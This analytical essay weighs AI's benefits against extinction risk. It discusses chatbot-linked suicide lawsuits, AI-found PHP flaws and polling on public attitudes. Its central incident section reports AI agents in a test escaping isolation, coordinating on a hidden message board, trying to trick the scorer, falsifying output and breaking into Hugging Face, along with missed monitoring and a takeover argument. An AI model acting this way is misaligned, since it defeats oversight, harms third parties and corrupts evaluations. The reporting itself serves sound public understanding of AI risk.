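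The tests would have to reduce the risk of extinction far more if they also delayed major cures. Suppose AI would eventually prevent a tenth of all deaths, and the tests postponed this by three months. About 1.5 million people would die as a result, or 0.02 per cent of humanity. To save as many lives on average, the tests would have to reduce the chance of extinction by 0.02 percentage points. If the chance is 5 per cent, they would need to remove only 1/250 of it. If it is 0.1 per cent, they would need to remove about a fifth. If it is 0.01 per cent, even tests that removed all of it would, on average, cause more deaths than they prevented among people now alive.

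## What documented incidents show

Any calculation of whether AI is worth the risk needs a probability of catastrophe, which nobody can measure, so many people look to documented incidents instead. These are recorded events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or acted against its developers' intentions outside an experiment designed to make it do so. None has caused damage close to the scale of the catastrophes people warn about, so incidents can only be indirect evidence about the risk of extinction.

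Indirect evidence can still be good evidence. Investigators take near misses between airliners seriously because the same mistakes could cause a collision. How much a small event tells us about a larger one depends on whether they would have the same causes. A single incident can also prove that something is possible, which matters if people had said it could never happen, but it can't show how often to expect it, because that also depends on how many times it could have happened and did not.

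### Deaths after long conversations with chatbots

The most serious harm attributed to AI assistants and similar chatbots is suicide. In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and rejected the company's argument that the US constitution protected the chatbot's output as free speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Court filings in January 2026 showed that Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, had agreed to settle that case and several others, so no jury will decide what part the chatbot played in the boy's death.

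In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine brought the first such case against OpenAI, over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had isolated him from people close to him. They also alleged that OpenAI's systems had detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put continued use ahead of his safety (Fortune, 2025). Their lawyer wanted the trial to establish whether OpenAI had rushed a dangerous product to market to win the AI race.

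OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company pointed out in its court filing that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Adam had also told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. These facts are relevant but do not settle whether ChatGPT caused his death, because a chatbot can recommend help many times and still make things worse in other replies, and a bad reply may do the most harm to someone already at risk.

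More families have sued since. Many of the cases against OpenAI are now in a coordinated proceeding in California's state courts, according to a page by lawyers for one of the families (Tech Justice Law, *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*). In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a separate case about two deaths while the state cases continued (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). A Canadian mother sued in June over her daughter's death (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). On 16 October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. No verdict against OpenAI had been reported by then, so the claims remain allegations.

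Even a full count of suicides among users would be weak evidence of ChatGPT's effect. About 9 people in every 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, there would be more than 100,000 suicides a year among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users even if the product had no effect. The lawsuits have stronger evidence because the families have the conversations. But court records would not show the overall effect, because they would include only a few of the deaths ChatGPT caused and none of those it prevented. If it raised or lowered the total by 1 per cent, it would cause or prevent about a thousand deaths a year.

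Tests suggest that chatbots have improved. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports a study in which Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, tested several generations of chatbots on 690,853 distressed users simulated by language models. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, explicitly endorsed suicide in 2 per cent of cases and reinforced users' delusions in 82 per cent of chats. The latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google never endorsed suicide, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reinforced delusions in about 6 per cent of chats. Grok 4.5, from another developer, reinforced them in 36 per cent. Because the users were simulated, these percentages may not match what happens to real people, though the direction of change is clear.

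Platformer credits the lawsuits with some of the improvement, which is plausible. If so, companies corrected a serious fault only after people had died and their families had sued, while most users were happy with the product. That is a reason to doubt that a danger would show up in users' general satisfaction. It is also evidence that developers can fix harmful behaviour under pressure, although nobody would be left to apply that pressure after an extinction.

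### The PHP flaws

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after auditing the code with models from OpenAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the problem leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before website owners could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) records that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

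A published fix for a security flaw also helps attackers, who can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw, then exploit it on websites that haven't installed the update. This was true long before AI, but turning a fix into a working attack used to take a skilled person days or weeks. If a model can do it in hours, website owners who wait until the end of the month to update may be too late.

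SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported that attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. By 26 October, there were no reports of the mass attacks people had feared. But five days is a short time, and attackers who steal data quietly may go unnoticed for months.

It is unclear whether AI made the web safer or more dangerous in this case. The flaws were in PHP before the audits, but without AI they might have stayed hidden for years, so the researchers may have put websites in danger sooner. Criminals might also have found the flaws with the same models and told nobody, in which case the researchers prevented a disaster. The event makes a large AI-assisted cyberattack easier to imagine, and such an attack might be catastrophic under California's legal definition, but the event has little bearing on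 whether AI could kill everyone.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 problems called ExploitGym. It ran many copies of its models as agents on these problems. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. They broke into Hugging Face between 8 and 13 July.

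*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI. The inquiry found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on a test, and 700 of them joined an attack. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 per cent of the activity.

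According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on other companies' services during the attack.

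Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses AI to pick out suspicious activity. The company reported the attack to the police and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed unusual activity in its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. By then the agents had been reaching outside systems for well over a week.

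OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert and traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

The outside investigators found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring program. Early accounts, including OpenAI's own, had said that the agents were trying to steal the answers. But within four hours of starting to cooperate, the agents had found a way to produce the answer to any problem without solving it. They believed that the scoring program would check how they had got the answers. It did not, so the attack did nothing to improve their scores.

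OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and accepted that its models' behaviour had been misaligned. Its technical report called the events an "outlier scenario" that required several unusual conditions at once. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the problems before, and these made up 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. The agents were also exceptionally persistent and adopted goals from each other's messages. OpenAI described the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation. It paused some of its training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

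#### A badly run test

Jerry Kaplan, the Stanford lecturer who calls the fear of extinction nonsense, responded the day after OpenAI's announcement with *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* in Persuasion. He pointed out that OpenAI had switched off safeguards meant to prevent this behaviour and then told the models to find advanced ways of attacking software. He saw no sign that the models had goals of their own, because the AI "finished its assigned task and dutifully reported its results".

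The computer scientist Cal Newport likewise thought the system had done what its designers built it to do, and blamed OpenAI's "sloppiness". He cited a Financial Times report that the company had been warned its approach could lead to such an incident. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told an interviewer that basic engineering would have prevented the break-in. She also argued that OpenAI benefits from talk of rogue machines because it makes the company look less to blame and its products more powerful (AI Now Institute).

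OpenAI's findings support much of this. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses with its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had developed monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* quotes Stephen Casper of Harvard, who thought the test was neither well isolated nor well monitored.

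These facts make the break-in weak evidence about how often a person using ChatGPT will encounter such behaviour. They are less reassuring about dangers during development, because companies have to test a model's most dangerous abilities before they know which safeguards it needs, and they learn less if the safeguards are switched on. A new model may therefore be most dangerous during such tests, when it has the fewest restrictions and its developers know least about it.

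#### A prediction come true

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander lists most of the same mitigating facts but still considers the incident a textbook case of misalignment. In the best-known thought experiment about misaligned AI, a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into paperclips. That machine is also doing what it was told. Alexander recalls that critics thought language models had made the story irrelevant, because they imitate people and do not pursue goals. Forecasters replied that companies would train later models to succeed at long tasks, which would give them goals again. According to Alexander, the agents at OpenAI behaved as those forecasters expected.

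Evidence that came out after Kaplan wrote makes his description harder to defend. Some agents stopped working on their own problems and gathered credentials and access for the group to use. This resembles the theoretical prediction that systems with very different goals will seek similar means of achieving them. Agents deliberately falsified output in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined, although all the cases they saw were simple trials that a reader would easily notice.

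Many agents also had enough information to know that they were exceeding their instructions. One reasoned that it should not harm real systems and paused, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, but none in which one did. Since some agents refused under the same conditions, the test's instruction to attack does not fully explain why others took part.

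Poor security explains how the agents were able to reach Hugging Face, but not why they tried. The incident therefore calls for investigating the agents' behavior as well as improving security. Kaplan would object to treating a program like a dishonest person, and he calls any failure by a program to carry out its owner's intentions a "bug". Alignment researchers mean something close to this by "misalignment". The more important disagreement is about whether engineers can keep finding and removing such bugs as systems become more capable.

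#### What it implies about extinction

The break-in is good evidence that an AI system can pursue an outcome its developers did not intend, contrary to one argument for dismissing the warnings. It also shows that a leading company could fail for weeks to understand what its own agents were doing. The case for taking the risk of extinction seriously includes both points, which were easier to doubt before July.

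Experts had less reason to change their views of AI's abilities. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, points out that expert assessments and tests had already suggested that the best models could carry out an attack like this. Someone who had followed that research would have learned more from the incident about how models behave and how carefully companies supervise them than about what models can do.

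Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, drew a much stronger conclusion, writing that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", beginning with a takeover of the AI company. She argued that the agents were numerous, cooperative and ambitious, and that another jump of the same size could lead them to maintain a hidden presence inside the company. She expected leading agents to be capable of this within six months. On 19 July, agents gained full control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. The outside investigators did not examine this event because it fell outside the period they had agreed to study.

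Her "50 per cent" is a judgment about distance, not a probability, and nobody knows how hard the remaining steps would be. The agents were also far from hiding successfully. They overloaded one of OpenAI's systems until it failed, interfered with each other's work, and wrote down their plans in reasoning that investigators could read. METR and Redwood found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scoring program. However, the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to help analyse the transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled them about the other agents.

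The incident adds no support for several claims that the extinction argument needs. The agents' goals concerned a test, and there is no evidence that they had any goals that would have outlasted it. They did not try to hurt anyone. The incident also does not show whether a more capable system could keep control against determined opposition, or how it would kill the last survivors. Someone who thought these later steps almost impossible can accept everything in OpenAI's report and still think extinction very unlikely.

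### How incidents are counted

Two public registers try to track AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts reports from anyone. Its editors decide which to include and group reports of the same event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news articles and uses AI to summarise and classify them. The OECD separates "incidents", in which AI led to harm, from "hazards", in which it plausibly could have.

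The OECD's entry for the break-in, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, shows the limits of automatic classification. The software classed the event as an incident because it counted the compromise of Hugging Face as a disruption of critical infrastructure. That label is questionable because Hugging Face is a site where people share AI models, and electricity and hospitals did not depend on it. According to a disclaimer on the page, its contents do not represent the official views of the OECD or its members.

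The registers are useful for finding examples, but their totals are poor evidence of whether AI is becoming more dangerous. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 events in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56 per cent more than the year before. Over roughly the same period, ChatGPT's weekly users tripled from 100 million to 300 million. Incidents per ChatGPT user therefore fell by almost half, but this is not a real accident rate, because the database also covers driverless cars, faked videos and many other uses of AI.

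Incident counts also rise when people search more carefully. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed its own records and disclosed that Claude models had already broken into systems belonging to three other companies. Similarly, journalists are more likely to report a chatbot's part in a death now that several families have sued. Alexander asks how many break-ins have happened without anyone outside the companies learning of them. There is some reason to wonder, since Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI knew its models were involved.

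Entries can also represent very different amounts of harm, so the total number of incidents is a poor measure of harm overall. The Hugging Face break-in, which involved hundreds of agents and thousands of separate actions, counts as one incident, and so does a chatbot giving a customer the wrong refund policy.

Nobody keeps a comparable register of harms that AI prevented. If a person in despair calls a friend because an assistant suggested it, the conversation leaves no public record. A programmer who uses AI to fix a flaw before anyone exploits it may mention the fix in a list of changes that few people read. Everyday benefits are even less visible, because nobody reports that an assistant translated a letter correctly. Judging AI by recorded incidents alone would therefore make it look worse than it is, although many harms also go unrecorded because the victims never find out that AI was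 involved.

The response to the break-in shows how easily a register could miss a benefit of AI. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, and finished in hours work that usually takes days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then used GLM-5.2, a freely available model, on its own computers. Safeguards that protect the public from criminals had hindered a victim during an attack, and databases are unlikely to record that harm either.

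### Why a small accident can have a large effect

The break-in killed nobody and did limited damage, while road accidents kill more than a million people a year. Kaplan uses the comparison to argue that society accepts large harms from useful technology. To explain why people react so differently to such events, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that an accident's effect on society depends partly on its "signal value", meaning what people think it reveals about the chance of similar or worse accidents. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because people already know that trains sometimes crash, but a small accident involving an unfamiliar technology may alarm the whole country if people take it as a sign that experts cannot control it.

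Slovic's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Part of a reactor's core melted, but nobody died at the plant and scientists expected few if any later deaths from cancer. The accident still led to stricter regulation, greater public opposition and enormous costs for the nuclear industry. US electricity companies had already been cancelling reactors because of rising costs and weaker demand, so the accident was only one cause of the industry's decline.

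A strong reaction to an accident can be reasonable when the accident reveals a wider weakness. At Three Mile Island, the operators misunderstood what was happening inside the reactor and made the problem worse, and the same weakness could have had much worse results elsewhere. But if an accident depended on a fault peculiar to one reactor, it would be a mistake to infer much about the others. The dispute over Hugging Face is largely about whether the incident came from a fault peculiar to one test or from a wider problem. OpenAI has described it both as an "outlier scenario", which suggests the first, and as a "warning shot", which suggests the second. The later disclosure about Claude supports the second description, because it involved a different company's models.

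Signal value also depends on what people knew beforehand. A specialist who had read the test results Barry describes had less to learn from the break-in than someone who thought of AI as a tool for writing emails. The public may therefore react more strongly than experts to the same event without being less rational.

Driverless cars are one of the few cases in which surveys measured opinion shortly before and after an accident involving AI. In late 2017 the American Automobile Association found that 63 per cent of US drivers would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. In March 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The figure rose to 73 per cent the following month and was still 71 per cent in early 2019.

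The timing suggests that the accident increased people's fear, but a Tesla driver using the company's driver-assistance system also died that March, and the surveys cannot separate the two effects. Isolating the effect of the Hugging Face break-in would be even harder, because comparing a June survey with an October one would measure the combined effect of OpenAI's admission in July, the detailed reports in August and Jacob Coxon's resignation in September.

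## What surveys find about benefits and risks

Americans use AI more every year, but more of them view it negatively than positively. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, written for the research site Our World in Data, Roser (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative answers than positive ones in all five.

Roser included only probability samples, for which pollsters pick people at random, mostly by post or phone. He left out opt-in online panels, which anyone can join. In one opt-in poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3 per cent when the Pew Research Center put the same question to a probability sample.

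| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Negative answer | Middle answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% expect more harm than good in their daily lives | Not offered | 34% |
| Gallup and Bentley University | 4–11 May | 3,270 | 39% think AI does more harm than good | 52% | 9% |
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% are more concerned than excited | 37% | 9% |
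| Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | 57% call AI bad for society | Not offered | 42% |

The fifth survey, by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, questioned 1,320 adults in June and July.

The share of positive answers depends heavily on whether people can choose a middle one. It was 9 per cent in both surveys that offered a middle answer, and 34 and 42 per cent in the two that did not. The negative share varied less, so many people in the middle may lean towards a favourable view when they have to choose a side, although the questions also differed in other ways. A writer could accurately cite Pew to say that the worried outnumber the excited by more than five to one, or Ipsos to say that the country is split 57 to 42.

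### Good for me, bad for society

ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports the results of the October survey, which Ipsos carried out for ABC News and the Washington Post and which asked about benefits as well as risks. While 57 per cent of people called AI bad for society, 49 per cent called it bad for them personally and 50 per cent called it good for them. A survey of this size can easily be off by two percentage points, so people were evenly divided on the personal question. Those with strong feelings were mostly negative on both questions. Seventeen per cent thought AI extremely bad for society and 2 per cent extremely good, while 15 per cent thought it extremely bad for them personally and 3 per cent extremely good.

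Fifty per cent of respondents called AI good for them and 42 per cent called it good for society, so at least 8 per cent thought it was good for them but not for society. These respondents did not infer from their own experience that AI is good overall.

Ipsos also asked about specific consequences of AI's growth. Nearly three-quarters of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, 65 per cent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 62 per cent saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make decisions without it. Thirty-three per cent saw a high risk of human extinction, while 34 per cent saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier.

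That 34 per cent is close to what Pew found in February. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that 49 per cent of adults used chatbots and 30 per cent said that chatbots helped their productivity. The two totals from October do not show how many people both feared extinction and expected easier tasks, which could be anywhere from nobody to nearly everyone who feared extinction.

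People judge AI differently for themselves and for society partly because users get most of the benefit of their own use but only a small part of the harm. A student who has AI write an essay saves an evening. If most students do it, employers stop trusting their degrees, and each student is hurt by what the others did. Every one of them could reasonably call AI good for them and bad for education.

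People also learn about the benefits and risks in different ways. They know from experience whether an assistant helped them write a letter, but they hear about hacking and mass layoffs mostly from the news, which seldom covers routine successes.

Jobs provide the clearest example of the gap. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from March, found that 70 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30 per cent of workers were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete. Both groups could be right, since if AI eliminated one job in ten, nine workers in ten would keep theirs. But some of the 69 per cent who were unconcerned may have found it hard to imagine losing their own job. In April, Balara's *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (2026) reported a similar distinction in a Fox News poll. Voters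 who thought AI hurt US job creation outnumbered those who thought it helped by 35 percentage points, compared with a difference of 5 points for people's daily lives.

In February, Pew asked people what effect they expected AI to have over the next 20 years, both on society and on themselves. Forty per cent expected a negative effect on society and 16 per cent a positive one, while 31 per cent expected a negative effect on themselves and 23 per cent a positive one. Both questions covered the same period, so the gap does not arise only because people compare benefits today with harms in the future.

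### How opinion has changed

Pew has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 37 per cent said yes in 2021, 38 per cent in 2022 and 52 per cent in 2023. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and warnings of extinction became prominent the following spring, so either might help to explain the jump. The share has since stayed between 50 and 52 per cent, although products improved and warnings grew louder over the next three years.

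Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a different trend. The share of people who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. The rise reversed nearly all of the earlier improvement, which had barely shown up in Pew's results. Whether opinion appears to be souring therefore depends on whether the comparison starts in 2023 or 2025.

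Both surveys took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but Quinnipiac has polled Americans both before and since. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, put it at 53 per cent. The break-in and the resignation at Anthropic happened between the last two polls, but did not make people noticeably more pessimistic about AI in their own lives.

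Opinion about the speed of development was just as steady. Pew found in February that 63 per cent of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, and YouGov got the same figure in July. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported 64 per cent in an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation.

Fear of particular dangers may still have grown. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) uses a poll from 18 to 21 September, less than two weeks after the resignation. The rising concern it reports does not necessarily conflict with Quinnipiac's finding, because people can become more afraid of rogue agents without changing their minds about an assistant that helps them with spreadsheets.

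### Whether using AI makes people less worried

People who use AI regularly view it much more favorably than other people do. In a March poll with the Economist, YouGov asked Americans whether they expected AI to affect society positively or negatively.

| Experience of AI | Share of Americans | Expect mostly or entirely positive effects | Expect mostly or entirely negative effects |
|---|---|---|---|
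| Use it regularly | 22% | 39% | 26% |
| Have used it, but not regularly | 43% | 14% | 51% |
| Have seen it used but never used it | 17% | 4% | 62% |
| Have neither used it nor seen it used | 14% | 2% | 60% |

YouGov's respondents come from an opt-in panel, so its percentages are less reliable than Pew's, but sampling problems are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Using AI may have made the regular users less worried, but the same pattern would appear if people who already liked AI were more likely to use it. Politics and income could also affect both use and opinion. In YouGov's poll, 28 per cent of very conservative people used AI regularly, compared with 18 per cent of very liberal people, and conservatives were also more likely to expect good effects. Quinnipiac found in March that 16 per cent of people in households earning more than $200,000 were very excited about AI, compared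 with 4 per cent of those in households earning less than $50,000. A well-paid lawyer, for example, may use AI every day at work and also have savings to live on if she loses her job to it.

In Quinnipiac's polls, worry about AI rose as its use spread, so use probably does not strongly reduce worry. The share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 per cent in the year to March 2026, while the share expecting harm rose by 11 percentage points.

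Regular use of AI could still have a weaker effect on opinion. If a tenth of Americans moved from occasional to regular use and adopted the opinions of existing regular users, negative views in that tenth would fall from 51 to 26 per cent, on YouGov's figures. This would lower the national figure by only 2.5 percentage points. Growing fear about jobs could easily outweigh that drop.

Pew's results are more complicated when broken down by age. The table combines figures from McClain and Park with figures from *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

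| Age | Use chatbots, 2024 | Use chatbots, 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2024 | More concerned than excited, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | 39% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | 47% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | 56% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 12% | 23% | 59% | 59% |

Pew slightly changed the wording of its question about use, but use clearly grew in every group. Worry has held steady nationally since 2023, though it rose sharply among the youngest adults, fell among people aged 50 to 64 and did not change among the oldest.

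Knowing more about AI may make people both more excited and more concerned about it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 12 per cent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very excited about it and 50 per cent were very concerned. Among people who said they knew hardly anything, the figures were 3 and 31 per cent. To find out whether using AI itself changes opinions, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or run an experiment that randomly assigns who uses it.

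### Age and party

Adults under 30 use chatbots the most and have the most negative view of AI. In October, 65 per cent of them told Ipsos that AI was bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of people aged 40 and over. Gallup found that the proportion of under-30s who think AI does more harm than good rose from 36 to 47 per cent in a year, the largest increase in any age group.

Many adults under 30 are starting careers, which may explain much of their greater pessimism about AI. In Pew's surveys, the share of them who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61 per cent in 2024 to 73 per cent in 2026. Their fear is consistent with hints that hiring of young people has slowed. But they also have other complaints. One in five said chatbots hurt their creativity, nearly as many as said chatbots helped it, whereas hardly anyone over 65 reported such harm. Older people were also more likely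 to be unsure what AI would do, which partly explains why fewer of them gave negative answers.

In the US, Democrats have overtaken Republicans in concern about AI. In Pew's surveys of 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 percentage points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI (Tech Brew, *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*, 2025). By 2025 the parties were level, at 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats (Bishop, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, Pew, 2025). In June 2026, 56 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited.

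People often take their view of an unfamiliar subject from politicians they trust. Donald Trump has promoted AI since returning to office in 2025, so Republicans may have become more comfortable with it and Democrats less so. These surveys cannot test that explanation, and AI also changed a lot over the period.

The difference is larger on questions about risk. YouGov found in September that 53 per cent of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans. In the October poll, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, a risk Trump had called a hoax a month earlier. Few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought either party was better at handling AI, and 67 per cent disapproved of how Trump was handling it.

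### Other countries

In 2025 Pew asked people in the United States and 24 other countries about their concern and excitement over AI. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that half of Americans were more concerned than excited, a larger share than in many of the other countries. South Korea had the lowest share, 16 per cent.

An Ipsos survey described in Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found even wider differences. More than three-quarters of people in China, Indonesia and Thailand thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with about 40 per cent in the United States and Canada. People who have seen new technology raise living standards may reasonably expect it to do so again. But Ipsos conducts these surveys online, and in poorer countries people who answer online surveys tend to be richer, better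 educated and more urban than the rest of the population. Some people in China may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes.

*Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that a Pew survey of 37 countries found a mixture of concern and excitement about AI, but pessimism about jobs and economic inequality. None of these questions was about extinction, so people in a country that likes AI products may be just as afraid as people elsewhere of losing control of later systems. Anyone who thinks humanity should consent to the risk collectively would need to know how people outside the United States see it, because Americans make up only about 4 per cent of the world's population.

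### What people mean by "concerned"

In its September poll, Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent of Americans were very concerned (38 per cent) or somewhat concerned (35 per cent) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Eleven per cent were not concerned at all.

That is more than twice the 33 per cent who told Ipsos two weeks later that there was a high risk of extinction. It is also far above the 27 per cent of voters who thought extinction by AI likely in a poll discussed in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). That poll took place before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the wording of the questions probably explains most of the difference. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent might call it unlikely and still be very concerned, because the outcome would be so bad.

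These polls are evidence of what people want governments to do, but none of the answers is an estimate of probability. One person might call a 5 per cent chance of extinction a "high risk" and another might use the phrase only for chances above 50 per cent, so the 73 per cent does not support any particular figure. Even a precise public estimate would be weak evidence about the technology, since most people have no special knowledge of it.

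When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous agents doing so. Some of those who fear for human survival may therefore be thinking of a terrorist with a biological weapon rather than a rogue machine.

#### Concern and priority

Few people treat the danger as a political priority. In the poll Jain discussed, the magazine The Argument questioned 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2 per cent who thought it likely and named AI. Allowing for rounding, most of those who named AI did not expect it to cause extinction.

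Some people who expect the end of humanity still care more about the price of food. They may have answered "likely" without thinking about it much, or they may believe it but assume that it is far away or that voting won't help. Jain argued that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. He cited the US Supreme Court's decision to end the constitutional right to abortion, which hurt Republicans much more than polls beforehand had suggested.

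#### How much slowing down people want

More Americans want AI companies to slow down than to stop. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for what US companies should do, 47 per cent chose slowing down and 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published twelve days earlier, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

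The result looks more lopsided when a poll offers only two options. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to managing the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The eight in ten could include both people who want a permanent ban and people who want companies to run a few more tests.

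Support for specific rules is also very broad. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9 per cent were opposed. Because the question mentioned this trade-off, the answers are more informative than simple approval of safety. But a slowdown could mean waiting three months for a better chatbot or ten years for a cancer treatment, and many people might accept only the first.

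In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. The poll did not make people choose between the two, so they could call both important without giving anything up. A pollster would learn more by asking how much extra people would pay for an assistant that had passed independent tests, or how long they would wait for it.

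### The data-centre votes

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. Opponents of data centres won nearly all of these votes, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota.

These votes are better evidence than polls of what people will do, but they are hard to interpret as a judgment on AI. Someone who relies on ChatGPT can vote against a nearby data centre to avoid its noise and its demand for local water and power, and still use ChatGPT if companies build the data centre elsewhere. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reported that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

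Quinnipiac had found the same objections in March, when 65 per cent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24 per cent supported one. Among the opponents, 72 per cent said electricity costs were part of the reason, 64 per cent water use and 41 per cent noise. However, Quinnipiac offered only those three reasons, so people who opposed the data centre because they feared AI could not say so.

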